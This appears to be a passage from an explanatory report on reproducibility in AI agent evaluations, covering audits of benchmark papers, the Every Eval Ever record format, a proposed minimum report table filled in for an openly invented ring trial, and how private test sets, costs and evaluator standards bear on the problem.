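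One auditor did all the scoring, and some of it looks inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper received 0.5 for model settings because it did not name the software that ran its open model, while the AgentBench paper received 1 despite the same omission. The paper for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, received 1 for cost because it reported training compute, but the SWE-bench paper also reported it and received 0. Giving SWE-bench full marks for settings and MBPP none for cost would change the means to 0.39 and 0.59, so the gap would shrink but remain.

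The sample is small and consists of papers that introduced benchmarks. Later reports of scores on those benchmarks may disclose more, particularly about scaffolds. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and conclude that software should write the record automatically. Their short additions to two existing scaffolds do this at the end of each run.

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for such records, with a public database. Each record has sections for who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores with an explanation of what they measure. An optional file holds individual responses or, for agents, complete rollouts. Converters translate results from Inspect, HELM and another common evaluation harness. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, originally recorded in 31 formats.

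The format accepts incomplete records because a strict one would have excluded most existing results. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of results did not identify the service that ran the model. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23% of results gave the temperature. When two results conflict, the database keeps both so that readers can see the disagreement, but the researchers acknowledge that the records cannot always explain it, especially when details of the model's server are missing.

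A rollout may look complete but lack information. When Terminus 2 shortens a long conversation, it combines the parts before and after into one file by default, and nobody can reconstruct the exact text the model received from that file. Another setting keeps the parts separate. Inspect, by default, saves the raw exchanges with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors. A laboratory in a ring trial should save all these exchanges so that it can look for access faults later.

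### A minimum report

The proposed list below combines the audit's template with settings that have changed scores in the comparisons described earlier. Its entries describe laboratory A's five runs in the invented ring trial, and the remaining details are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Success rate (pass@1) of one system on 100 listed tasks |
| Laboratory | A; no funding from the model's developer |
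| Tasks | Version 2.1.0, full set, checksum of the task files |
| Scaffold | Name, version 1.4.2, checksum of the standing prompt; shell and file editor; conversation summarised at 100,000 tokens |
| Evaluation harness | Name and version |
| Model | Open weights with checksum; server software and version |
| Model settings | Temperature 0.7; high reasoning effort; earlier reasoning sent back; responses capped at 32,000 tokens |
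| Dates | 3 to 5 November 2026 |
| Sandbox | Image digest; four processor cores; eight gigabytes of memory; network blocked |
| Limits per rollout | 60 minutes, 100 turns, two million tokens, one submission |
| Retries | Failed model calls up to five times; no rollout repeated |
| Grader | Hidden tests, version 2.1.0; no language model |
| Rollouts | 500 planned, 500 started, 497 graded |
| Outcomes | 310 passes, 171 wrong results, 12 timeouts, 4 out of memory, 3 lost connections |
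| Score | 62.0% with lost connections as failures, 62.4% without them; standard deviation between runs 2.2 points |
| Cost | 57.5 million tokens, $920 |
| Records | All rollouts and raw model responses kept; available to auditors |

If laboratories C and F had published this list, readers could have seen that the two used different task versions, retry rules and memory limits. Those differences accounted for about 11 of the 16 points. The list would have helped less with F's faulty grader, because a version number can show that two graders differ but not which one is right. Finding that out still requires reading rollouts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that reporting only passes and failures threatens the credibility of agent evaluations.

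### Private tests and small teams

Publishing full records conflicts with keeping test sets private. A successful rollout contains the task's instruction and a working solution, so releasing it can spoil the task for later models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a conflict in which evaluators need to protect their hidden tests and developers want to protect their systems.

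A laboratory can publish the whole minimum report without revealing a task. It can also publish results for each task under a code number, which would show whether two laboratories fail on the same ones. The rollouts could go to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and to everyone once the laboratory retires the tasks. Until the rollouts are public, outsiders have to trust the auditor. If the laboratory published a checksum of the rollouts on the same day as the score, readers could later confirm that nobody had altered them since.

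Keeping records takes little work once the software writes them automatically, but rerunning evaluations is a greater burden on a small team. Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens in its run on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which would cost $6,500 at a hypothetical average of $1 per million tokens. Each time the first part of the version number changes, the team has to pay for a new run of every model on its list. It can't rerun one model and apply the same correction to the rest, because the change from version 2.0 to 2.1 affected different systems by different amounts.

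Small teams can save money by reusing shared results. IBM Research reports that reproducing the results in the Every Eval Ever database would cost up to $370,000, excluding agent evaluations, reasoning models and repeated runs. A team can reuse those results only if the records are complete enough to show what the original laboratory ran.

### Rules for evaluators

ISO 5725 and ISO/IEC's standard for proficiency tests are published and apply to measurement in any field, so an organiser could use them for agents today. The general standard for testing laboratories requires them to take part in such comparisons, but it binds an AI evaluator only if the evaluator seeks accreditation under it. NIST's report on statistical models and the international network's July 2026 guidance are finished and advisory. The network has yet to publish its guidance on agents.

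The EU's AI Act requires reproducible risk assessments, according to Batzner and colleagues. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that the code does not define "appropriate" and that evaluators often get limited access and little time. A laboratory with only a week and no access to the raw responses would struggle to complete the minimum report.

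An agreement between the White House and large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, calls for outside assessment of safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified to assess them or what independence requires. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the agreement does omit these definitions. Accreditation to review a company's internal controls would not show that an assessor can measure an agent's success rate correctly.

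The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, also publishes minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest checks miss recent employment and pending job offers. Independence matters for trust, but it does not ensure that an evaluator's sandbox has enough memory.

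Stronger requirements are still proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US body to accredit and fund evaluators. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

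Requiring evaluators to pass a proficiency test on agent scores would be premature, because nobody yet knows how much results normally differ between competent laboratories. Without that figure, a regulator could still start by requiring evaluators to publish the minimum report with every score and to show that their sandbox and grader give the exact expected result for a scripted agent.
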